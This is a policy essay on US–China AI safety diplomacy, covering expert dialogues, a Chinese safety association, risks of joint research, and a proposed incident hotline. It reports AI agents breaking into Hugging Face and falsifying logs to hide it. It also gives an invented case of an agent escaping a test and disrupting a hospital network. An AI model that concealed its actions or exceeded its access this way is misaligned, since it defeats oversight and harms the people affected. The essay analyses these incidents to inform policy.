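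They spoke at one forum in each city about the danger of losing control of AI. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, Elmgren described ways of monitoring AI systems that are too complex for people to supervise alone, and Kelly presented a list of early warning signs based on the methods of intelligence agencies. They also talked privately with researchers, officials and people from industry, and considered some of these conversations the most substantive part of the trip. They came home convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue but reported no joint text.

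The three men were careful to say that they had gone to make "the American case" and that common cause with China was a strategic choice, not a concession. Nobody seems to have attacked the trip the way politicians attacked the Sanders panel the same week. The travellers' security careers and the lack of advance publicity probably both helped.

Concordia AI held its forum in Shanghai in July, at the World AI Conference, China's largest AI event. Brian Tse, a former GovAI affiliate, founded the organisation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists among the speakers Bengio, Xue, the American scholar Alondra Nelson, Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. They discussed open-weight models, global governance and AI systems that improve themselves. Bengio and Zhou had also spoken at the 2024 forum, so the meeting was not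 a one-off.

On 19 July, Concordia also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Anyone who follows Chinese models can use these results, even if they did not attend the forum.

Xi Jinping's keynote speech at the conference gave the event excellent political protection in China. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the conference as a crucial chance for Beijing to promote an alternative model for developing AI. An American who speaks there can therefore expect critics at home to say she helped Xi promote that model, even if she spent her time criticising Chinese safeguards.

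#### Who paid

Li lists the Berggruen Institute, the Minderoo Foundation and Open Philanthropy among the private donors to such expert dialogues, but does not say which meetings each one funded. The Berggruen Institute provided the building in Venice, according to *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the institute's own magazine, Noema. Singapore's government organised the Singapore conferences and shared the secretariat in 2026 with Concordia and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Kelly and colleagues do not say who paid for their trip, and the funders of the Fudan meeting and Concordia's forum do not seem to be public.

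The participants could easily fix this, and the accusations against GovAI and Sanders's guests gave them good reason to.

### How Chinese researchers built a safety association

When Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, some Chinese experts wanted one too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to reconstruct what happened next. Elmgren later travelled with Kelly and Beall.

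At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically when Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. The next month, the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system but did not specify which risks it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the institute, and people put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association.

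The association's founders designed it to avoid offending anyone important. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, so the government did not have to pick one over the others. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself or impose rules on developers. Such a role would have been hard to propose just after DeepSeek's success, when the leadership wanted AI to revive economic growth.

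The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Mandarin name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to stress safety abroad and growth at home. They found only an English version of the association's website.

One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little to do with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to run the association's affairs or to speak for industry. The center also says it provides testing services to the military sector, so an American official could reasonably ask what it might do with anything it learned.

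#### Limits at home

When Singer and colleagues wrote about the association in June 2025, it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the association, wrote that it had government support, but it was unclear which part of the government she meant. A foreign institute that reached an agreement with the association could not be sure that any Chinese developer would follow it.

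Chinese participants can warn about AI in strong terms. Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." But participants have much less freedom to demand that China slow down. University presidents are generally party officials, who keep research priorities close to national goals. Regulators have also required safety tests that deal mainly with politically sensitive content rather than losing control of AI.

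Fu's own article shows how a Chinese expert can work within these limits. She wanted the major powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry, but she also defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. She may well be right, but the argument also suits China, whose leading developers release their models openly.

American restrictions add another difficulty, since the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, like Zhipu, is on the Entity List. Singapore has nevertheless tested models with the academy. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), Elmgren and Guest had already recommended it as a possible partner for foreign safety institutes, along with CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Foreign governments can therefore work directly with the association's members, which are more likely than the association itself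 to have researchers to spare.

The best evidence that foreign ideas affected Chinese companies comes from outside the association. Only one Chinese developer signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, but an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry later released a Chinese version with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues conclude that safety ideas spread more easily when a country can adopt them for its own reasons. Signing either version does not show that a company changed its behaviour.

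### The security objection

Critics can oppose this work without thinking anyone involved is disloyal. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour some cooperation, describe four ways joint safety research could harm a participating country.

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. For example, developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to give answers that people prefer. This makes the model safer but also more useful.
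- It could help a rival catch up, through the results of the research or through the knowledge and equipment that the partners share to do it.
- It could expose secrets from outside AI. Researchers who want to know whether a model could attack a power grid may need to know how the grid is protected.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

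They then consider how these risks apply to four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its equipment, such as how many chips a data centre contains. Protocols are written procedures and good practice. Infrastructure covers shared software and computing power. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
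|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Possible if a check reveals something new about a model | Inspectors could learn about chips or a data centre's security | A partner could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Unlikely if both sides know the material | Unlikely unless the text is very detailed | No direct opening, but states can bend standards in their own favour |
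| Infrastructure | Possible, though probably a small effect | Limited, because both sides get the same tools | Depends on how closely it connects to national systems | Tampering, or misuse of shared computers |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Test methods can show a rival how to improve its model | Serious for cyberattacks and weapons, minor for false or biased answers | Joint tests may require special access to models |

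Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. A verification method only has to confirm or refute a claim, so the parties can limit what else it reveals. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols are easier still because they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

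Evaluations are riskier because a good tester tries to find out the most a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A method that gets better performance from a model during a safety test might therefore help a rival improve its own models. Even a set of questions about dangerous abilities gives someone who wants those abilities a way to measure progress.

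Safety researchers need powerful computers for large experiments, but a partner could use the same computers to build something harmful.

Bucknall and colleagues base this ranking on argument and examples, not on a record of joint projects that leaked secrets, and they do not try to weigh the benefits. The categories are also broad. A public set of questions about biased answers counts as an evaluation and is surely safer to share than access to a data centre, which would count as verification. The researchers acknowledge such differences within each area. Saad Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, works at the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding subjects that Americans and Chinese can discuss. However, he states this affiliation, and other researchers can check the reasoning.

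A more basic objection is that Bucknall and colleagues sort research by subject, while many American politicians care more about who the Chinese co-author works for. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* complains that the Pentagon still lets researchers it funds work with listed Chinese organisations in many cases, even ones widely known to support the Chinese military. On this view, even harmless joint research with a military laboratory is unacceptable, because it can give the laboratory contacts and experience. Bucknall and colleagues could agree, since they offer their four risks as a test in addition to the sanctions-list checks that universities are already supposed to make.

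#### A test that keeps the secrets at home

In this invented example, an American and a Chinese developer each want some assurance that the other tests whether its model will help with biological weapons, so they publish a joint protocol. Each developer writes 500 dangerous requests of the kinds listed in the protocol, half in English and half in Mandarin, and gives them to its own model on its own computers. Specialists grade the answers. The model passes if it gives harmful answers to no more than 10 requests (2 percent).

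Each developer keeps the weights, requests and answers to itself. In the simplest version, it also keeps the score private, because a rival could learn from a bad score that the model is a useful source of dangerous advice. Announcing only passes would not solve this, since the rival could then infer a failure from silence. The developers share only the protocol and what they learn about using it, such as that their graders miss more harmful answers in Mandarin.

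This version keeps all four risks low because it uses known methods, leaves out any special technique for drawing out a model's full abilities, reveals nothing about actual weapons, and needs no shared software that someone could tamper with. It should also satisfy American export lawyers, since the protocol is public. But the American developer would learn nothing about how dangerous the Chinese model is, and would have to trust that anyone had run the test.

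The developers could get more assurance by revealing a little more. Each could announce whether its model passed and let an inspector from Singapore recheck 50 of the 500 answers, chosen at random, at the developer's office. A developer whose model gave 40 harmful answers would have to mark 30 of them as harmless to reach the limit of 10. The inspector would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one of those false grades.

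The reviewer would also see some dangerous answers, so both governments would have to trust her. A developer could still cheat by writing 500 easy requests, so she would need to judge the requests as well as the grades. A rival would now also learn of any failed test. No version of this arrangement gives the developers both full proof and full secrecy, and they would probably argue about this for much longer than about the number of requests.

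The Singapore Consensus has not removed this difficulty. Casper and Mindermann, citing Bucknall and colleagues, describe safety research as often an area of mutual interest. But their priorities include harder tests of cyberattacks and studies of how much a model helps someone who wants to build a weapon, which are among the most sensitive evaluations. Americans and Chinese can agree that this work is urgent and then do it separately, which Bucknall and colleagues call coordination. For these subjects, that may be the most either government would accept.

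### The Human Rights Foundation's report

Safety research is a small part of the scientific exchange between China and the rest of the world, and critics have found more serious problems in the other parts. In December 2025 the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, released research by the consultancy Strategy Risks that it had funded. The foundation's summary, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), reports that two state-backed laboratories, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Zhejiang Lab, had written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. Their co-authors included people at MIT, Stanford and Oxford.

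The foundation described the co-authors of the 3,000 papers as "overseas researchers", which could include people in Singapore or Japan, so the number written with Western researchers is probably lower than the 3,000 Fox News reported. The two laboratories published 11,000 papers during the period, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs*, so a little over a quarter had foreign co-authors.

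The director of the Shanghai institute is a senior scientist at the state company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. Some of the joint research was on tracking several people through a crowd or recognising someone by the way they walk. The foundation counted 13 acknowledgements of funding from the US National Science Foundation in the Shanghai institute's work, three from the National Institutes of Health and one from the Office of Naval Research. In Britain, a University of Bath programme with $13 million of public money formally listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner.

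The foundation mostly describes how the police could use such research and gives much less evidence that they used any particular paper. It warns, for example, that medical imaging techniques could be extended to identify people on a large scale. That is possible, but the same is true of much computer vision research, including work done without Chinese collaborators.

None of the examples is research on preventing AI accidents or misuse, so the figure of 3,000 is a very poor measure of the size of joint safety work. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists no contributors employed by either laboratory. The Shanghai institute is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director sits on the consensus's steering committee.

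Safety researchers can still learn from the report. Grant-makers rarely list Chinese laboratories as recipients, so a partner can benefit from a public grant without the checks a recipient would face. A safety researcher could make the same mistake as a computer vision specialist. The foundation wants universities to examine their partners' human rights records and disclose all international partnerships, which seems a small burden for most of the work described here.

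Some safety methods could also help a government control its own people. Casper and Mindermann want developers to monitor models in use to identify vulnerable users, and to build systems that trace agents' actions. These measures have good purposes, but a security ministry could use them too. A filter that recognises questions about dangerous viruses could be retrained on different data to recognise criticism of the Communist Party. The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe mainly concern damage to a rival country, so anyone who uses them should separately consider what a partner's government might do to its own citizens.

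### Robust, or too small to attack?

Li argues that these ties survive because they need no diplomatic agreement or government budget and because the participants have known each other for years. He contrasts them with American and Chinese cooperation on climate change, which depended on leaders' support and shrank sharply when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

Events in the spring of 2026 partly support him. Chinese experts contributed to the Singapore conference only seven weeks after CAST confirmed its penalties over NeurIPS. One of them worked for Huawei, whose researchers had briefly seemed to be barred from NeurIPS. It surely helped that an Asian government hosted the conference and that no American foundation decided who could take part.

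Li also claims that research cooperation intensified under Trump, but his evidence for this is weaker, consisting largely of a list of meetings and documents. People crossed borders to attend, but there is no sign that they brought unreleased models or secret data. They did produce a text that both sides accept. Neither side could have done this alone, since an American list of research priorities, however good, would not show what Chinese scientists think.

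The meetings also seem to have little effect on American policy, which may help explain why so few politicians have tried to stop them. Li acknowledges that the researchers who meet their Chinese counterparts largely work apart from the experts who brief Congress on AI. For instance, he knows of no mechanism for bringing the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary's definitions into NIST's standards.

The survival of these channels is only weak evidence that they are robust. Critics attacked the panel in the Capitol, which anyone could watch, but there are no reports that a government refused visas for the Singapore conference or tried to scare off its donors. If a government did either, the damage could spread quickly, because the same people take part in several channels. Xue has signed two of the Dialogues' statements, helped steer the Singapore Consensus and spoken at Concordia's forum. Li thinks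 such personal ties would outlast the closure of any one channel. They probably would, but a visa ban on a few dozen people could weaken most of the channels at once.

The participants would face a much harder test if they tried something more ambitious, such as checking each other's unreleased models. American developers would have to consult export lawyers, and Chinese researchers would need the cooperation of companies that their association has no authority over. Politicians in both countries could also object that the participants were sharing something more valuable than a document anyone can download.

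## The AI dialogue between the American and Chinese governments

The experts who met in Singapore and Shanghai could agree on texts, but only officials can promise that one government will warn the other about a dangerous AI system. American and Chinese officials went 28 months without a formal dialogue on AI. They resumed it in September 2026 under Donald Trump, who says that beating China matters most in AI. By the end of November, the two governments had agreed to set up a line for reporting incidents and, according to the Americans, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. Neither had published rules for carrying out these promises.

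### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides published no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

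At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This required no change in American nuclear policy, which had included the same rule since 2022. Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, so Biden had no time to build on the agreement.

The new administration let the talks lapse. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but they concentrated on trade.

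### Beijing and Washington

The leaders discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, though the clearest result of that visit was a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the May and September summits together with improving communication on AI risks. Officials held no dialogue on AI until the weekend before the September summit, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed it during their eighth round of trade talks. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

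Security officials and diplomats ran the Geneva talks, while trade negotiators run the talks that succeeded them. Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the officials in Geneva could not count on. But a quarrel about tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks too, and few trade negotiators know how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished the summit without a formal agreement on AI. The White House then announced one late on Friday, 25 September, in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both.

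| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning line | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

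The two governments' texts are almost identical in substance, so officials had probably negotiated the wording together. The texts differ on the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the latter, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government used "AI" throughout its text and again in its account of what Xi told Trump in November, so any agreement had no visible effect on its usage.

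Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not exist yet, so a lawyer could argue that, under the American text, the channel does not yet apply to anything. The White House clearly means all AI. A written definition of an "SI incident" would settle the matter, but neither government has published one.

### What an incident channel needs

Making a hotline useful takes governments much longer than announcing one. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

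Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, wants both the United States and China to first require companies to report serious incidents domestically, because neither government can warn the other about an accident it has not heard of. Trump's AI task force announced such a duty for American developers in October. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but that rule applies more clearly to the victim of an attack, such as a hospital, than to the developer of the AI agent carrying it out. A reporting duty also works only if the developer notices the incident. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

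The governments would also need to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country would probably qualify. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks with AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons. In written comments to the news agency AFP, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

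The dialogue needs technical staff who can understand the messages, and Triolo thinks they could work from existing safety institutions or new bodies. CAISI is the obvious American candidate. China's safety association would be a poor match because it appeared to have no staff of its own in 2025. A ministry would probably have to do the job instead.

#### An agent in a hospital network

In this invented example, an American developer is training an agent to find weaknesses in a simulated computer network. An engineer has left an internet connection open. The agent uses it to enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu and changes files on the server that holds patients' appointments.

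After two hours, an engineer notices the traffic and stops the agent. By then the hospital's appointment system has failed and its staff are turning patients away. After five hours, the developer has worked out which addresses the agent reached and reports them to the American government. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators have traced the intrusion to American servers. Without a channel, they have to guess, possibly during a dispute over Taiwan, whether it was an accident or the work of a criminal or an American intelligence agency.

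With a channel, American officials could send a notice in the sixth hour. They would give the times and addresses, explain that an agent had escaped from a test and that the developer had stopped it, and name someone the hospital's engineers could call. They would not need to disclose the model's weights, the training method or the names of other systems the agent had tried to enter.

The choice of threshold affects how soon the notice goes out. The American developer can see that its agent entered the network, but only the hospital can see that patients are suffering. If the rule requires proof of serious harm, American officials may wait for information that only China has. If unauthorised access is enough, they can send the warning at once. But an access rule would produce more notices. If American agents entered 12 Chinese systems without permission in one year and interrupted a service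 in two of them, the access rule would lead to 12 notices and the harm rule to two. Twelve notices would give the staff regular practice, but also give Beijing a detailed record of how often American companies lose control of their agents.

Sensitive information is harder to handle. To repair its server properly, the hospital needs to know which software flaw the agent used. The same flaw may exist in thousands of American hospitals, and Chinese intelligence could exploit it before they fix it. American officials could first advise the hospital to disconnect the server, then describe the flaw a few days later when a repair is available, but the patients would wait longer. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well both sides protect such information.

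Chinese officials might also not believe the notice. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists The Straits Times cites, thinks a hotline could help but finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An intelligence agency that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same message, with correct addresses, and then stop the traffic on time, so the details would help the engineers but would not prove anyone's intentions. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe the message if they had already received several about minor incidents and had been able to check them. This favours the lower threshold and the regular contact that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy recommend in their title. Steve Kelly is the retired FBI agent who had travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April.

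### The November exchange

On 10 November, at the sixtieth anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, Bessent described what he wanted from the dialogue. He said that Trump had directed him to begin it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Its purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times quotes him. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command.

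At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relationship, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The site also reported that Bessent planned to focus on "super intelligence" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the following week.

Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, which Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes as a relationship of "strategic stability".

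The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

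The agreement is also much vaguer. Neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The Czech site asks whether a commander could simply approve a whole operation or whether somebody would have to confirm each strike. A commander who approves 500 targets from an AI system's list in one minute would meet the first standard but hardly the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

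The lack of a text is harder to excuse because on 19 November, in Shenzhen, the two leaders and Russia's leader published a declaration on peace in which they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They could have included a sentence about military AI. Perhaps China did not accept Bessent's wording, or the presidents discussed the subject too briefly for anyone to draft a text. Until Beijing confirms it, it is best to treat the agreement as the American account of a conversation.

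It is unclear whether the promised exchange between officials took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to 凤凰网. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then reported that the two sides had confirmed a dialogue for 27 November and that their teams were working out its agenda and participants. No account of a meeting on that date seems to be public. The governments may have met in private, postponed the session, or decided that the talks in Shenzhen were enough. The leaders discussed AI in November, but nobody has confirmed that the incident channel works or published any testing practices that the two countries exchanged.

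American and Chinese defence officials spent two days on crisis communication in Washington at the start of November, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These military groups have names, regular participants and a narrow subject, which the AI dialogue still mostly lacks. But the two militaries were making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Officers like these will have to turn the promise about military AI into instructions if it is to affect how anyone fights.

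### Bessent and the hawk's advantage

In April, Bessent attacked Bernie Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to speak about AI regulation. Seven months later he was preparing to discuss safety testing with the Chinese government, and no prominent Republican seems to have called that disloyal. One possible explanation is found in the saying "only Nixon could go to China". Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so few Americans could suspect him of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. A hawk, known for favouring force and pressure, may lose less political support by cooperating with an enemy than a dove, known for favouring compromise.

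Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this idea with survey experiments on Americans. Participants read about an imaginary president's dealings with a foreign rival, then said whether they approved. The researchers randomly varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove and whether he offered conciliation. This let them separate the effect of a leader's reputation from the many other ways in which real hawks and doves differ.

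The important measure is how much approval hawkish and dovish presidents each lose by being conciliatory. In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of people approve of each president if he keeps a hard line. If he makes a peace offer, approval falls to 55 percent for the hawk and 45 percent for the dove. The hawk loses 5 points and the dove loses 15, so the hawk's advantage is 10 points. Comparing only the final figures would mislead if one president had been more popular to begin with.

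Mattes and Weeks did find that hawks had an advantage in pursuing peace, whether the effort succeeded or failed. They found support for two explanations. People had more confidence in conciliation when a hawk pursued it, presumably because a hawk would not try it without good cause. People were also more likely to regard a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

The first reason fits the events of November quite well. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A voter who worries about China could conclude that people this determined to win would not agree to a warning line unless it served the United States. The dialogue continued despite a spying allegation involving Jensen Huang,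 who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before the summit. China called the allegation groundless, and Bessent said the presidents did not discuss it.

Any of several differences besides reputation could explain why Bessent escaped criticism. Unlike Sanders, who had no power to negotiate, Bessent spoke for a government that could demand something in return. He also proposed no limit on American companies, while Sanders wanted to halt the building of data centres. Republicans had an obvious reason not to criticise their own president's treasury secretary. And between April and November, AI agents had broken into real computer systems, which made the danger easier to believe in.

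Biden's record is a further complication. His officials talked to China about AI in Geneva without causing a great scandal, and when Ted Cruz complained about foreign influence that November, he meant Britain and other European countries. Biden had been tough on China, imposing strict chip controls, but he was a Democrat and the talks still did him no serious political harm. Narrow, quiet meetings between officials may carry little political risk for almost any administration.

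The experiments do not settle the matter. The participants judged an imaginary president, not one they already loved or hated, and the researchers did not ask them about AI. The results also do not show how Congress, the Pentagon or the Chinese public would react, or whether a hawk's agreement has any useful content, since a president could use his reputation to defend an empty one.

Even if the advantage is real, it probably protects hawks much more than it protects other people who want to cooperate. Bessent's dialogue did not make it safer for an American scientist to speak at an event alongside a Chinese one. It might even make her position worse, since officials could now tell her to leave the subject to them.

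### How much to ask of the dialogue

Many American specialists want to start with a modest exchange. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA the most realistic aim was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chan believes Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

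Others want to go much further. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, argued in Shenzhen on 7 November that the two countries should mainly cooperate on AI and stop stretching the idea of national security, according to HK01. He wanted fewer barriers to scientific and educational exchange. That would help safety researchers, but it would also help China obtain technology that the United States is trying to withhold, so American officials have reason to consider safety research separately from other exchanges. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, wants more precision on military AI, with clearly defined limits and realistic scenarios of how an error could start or worsen a war. His proposal is more demanding than Bessent's promise but does not require either side to trust the other with its models.

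Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the Washington summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Trump's remarks to reporters on 20 November give this view some support. He said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

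McGuire is probably right about treaties and shared research on powerful models, which would require each government to reveal or give up something valuable. An incident channel requires much less, because a country can warn another about a runaway agent and still try to build better agents. The dialogue's place in the trade talks may threaten it sooner than the rivalry over models does. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if tariffs return, Bessent and He may stop meeting before their staff have agreed what counts as an incident.

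## Investigations of scientists with Chinese ties, 2018–2022

Governments can restart a dialogue more easily than they can win back scientists who have quietly stopped working with Chinese colleagues. The best measurements of such withdrawal come from an earlier episode that had little to do with AI. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, questioned universities about hundreds of scientists' ties to China. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, but tens of thousands of others had Chinese co-authors, and their work seems to have suffered too.

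### The programme and its cases

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018. The Department of Justice (2021) listed its aims as prosecuting hackers and thieves of trade secrets, protecting infrastructure and supply chains, and exposing unregistered foreign agents. Another goal, which concerned universities directly, was for prosecutors to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers whom China had co-opted into transferring technology.

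The Justice Department had real spies to pursue. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal trade secrets. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A former CIA officer received 19 years in prison for conspiring to give China defence information, and two married hospital researchers went to prison for conspiring to steal research on childhood diseases and sell it in China. In about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions, the department alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. In remarks reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said his agents opened a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every 10 hours. That would be almost 900 a year, though opening a case requires much less evidence than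 winning a conviction.

Prosecutors usually accused academics of hiding a Chinese job, grant or income, not of giving China secrets. MIT Technology Review counted about 20 indicted academics in the first three years, only one of whom was formally accused of stealing secrets, according to The Wire China. Four had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by then.

Some academics had hidden substantial ties to China. A rheumatology professor in Ohio was sentenced to 37 months in prison for making false statements and had to repay the NIH more than $3.4 million. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department, in a case about his undeclared role in the Thousand Talents Program, which China used to recruit scientists working abroad. The Van Andel Research Institute paid $5.5 million to settle allegations that it had not told the NIH about Chinese grants to two of its researchers.

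Other cases failed. After a mistrial, a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and a juror told The Intercept (2021) that "it was the most ridiculous case." In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), because they could not sustain them, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. That September a judge threw out the fraud case against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*). An appeals court overturned Tao's remaining conviction, for a false statement, in 2024.

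### The letters from the NIH

The NIH worked mostly in private. In August 2018 its director warned universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and its officials then began sending them the names of particular scientists.

Defenders of the inquiries can point to what officials found. ASBMB's *NIH continues to investigate scientists' foreign ties* reports that the NIH had results for 189 scientists by June 2020. Seventy percent had not disclosed a foreign grant, 54 percent had not disclosed an award from a talent programme, and in 93 percent of cases the money under scrutiny came from China. ProPublica independently found more than 20 other Thousand Talents professors who seemed not to have fully disclosed their Chinese work. Michael Lauer, the NIH official in charge, told ProPublica that scientists who lacked integrity could not be trusted to produce accurate data.

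These figures suggest that the NIH usually had grounds for asking. They do not show how common concealment was, because officials selected the 189 scientists on suspicion. An undisclosed grant also does not mean that a scientist passed on anything valuable. But a funder has good reason to want foreign grants disclosed, since it may be paying for work that a foreign government has already paid for.

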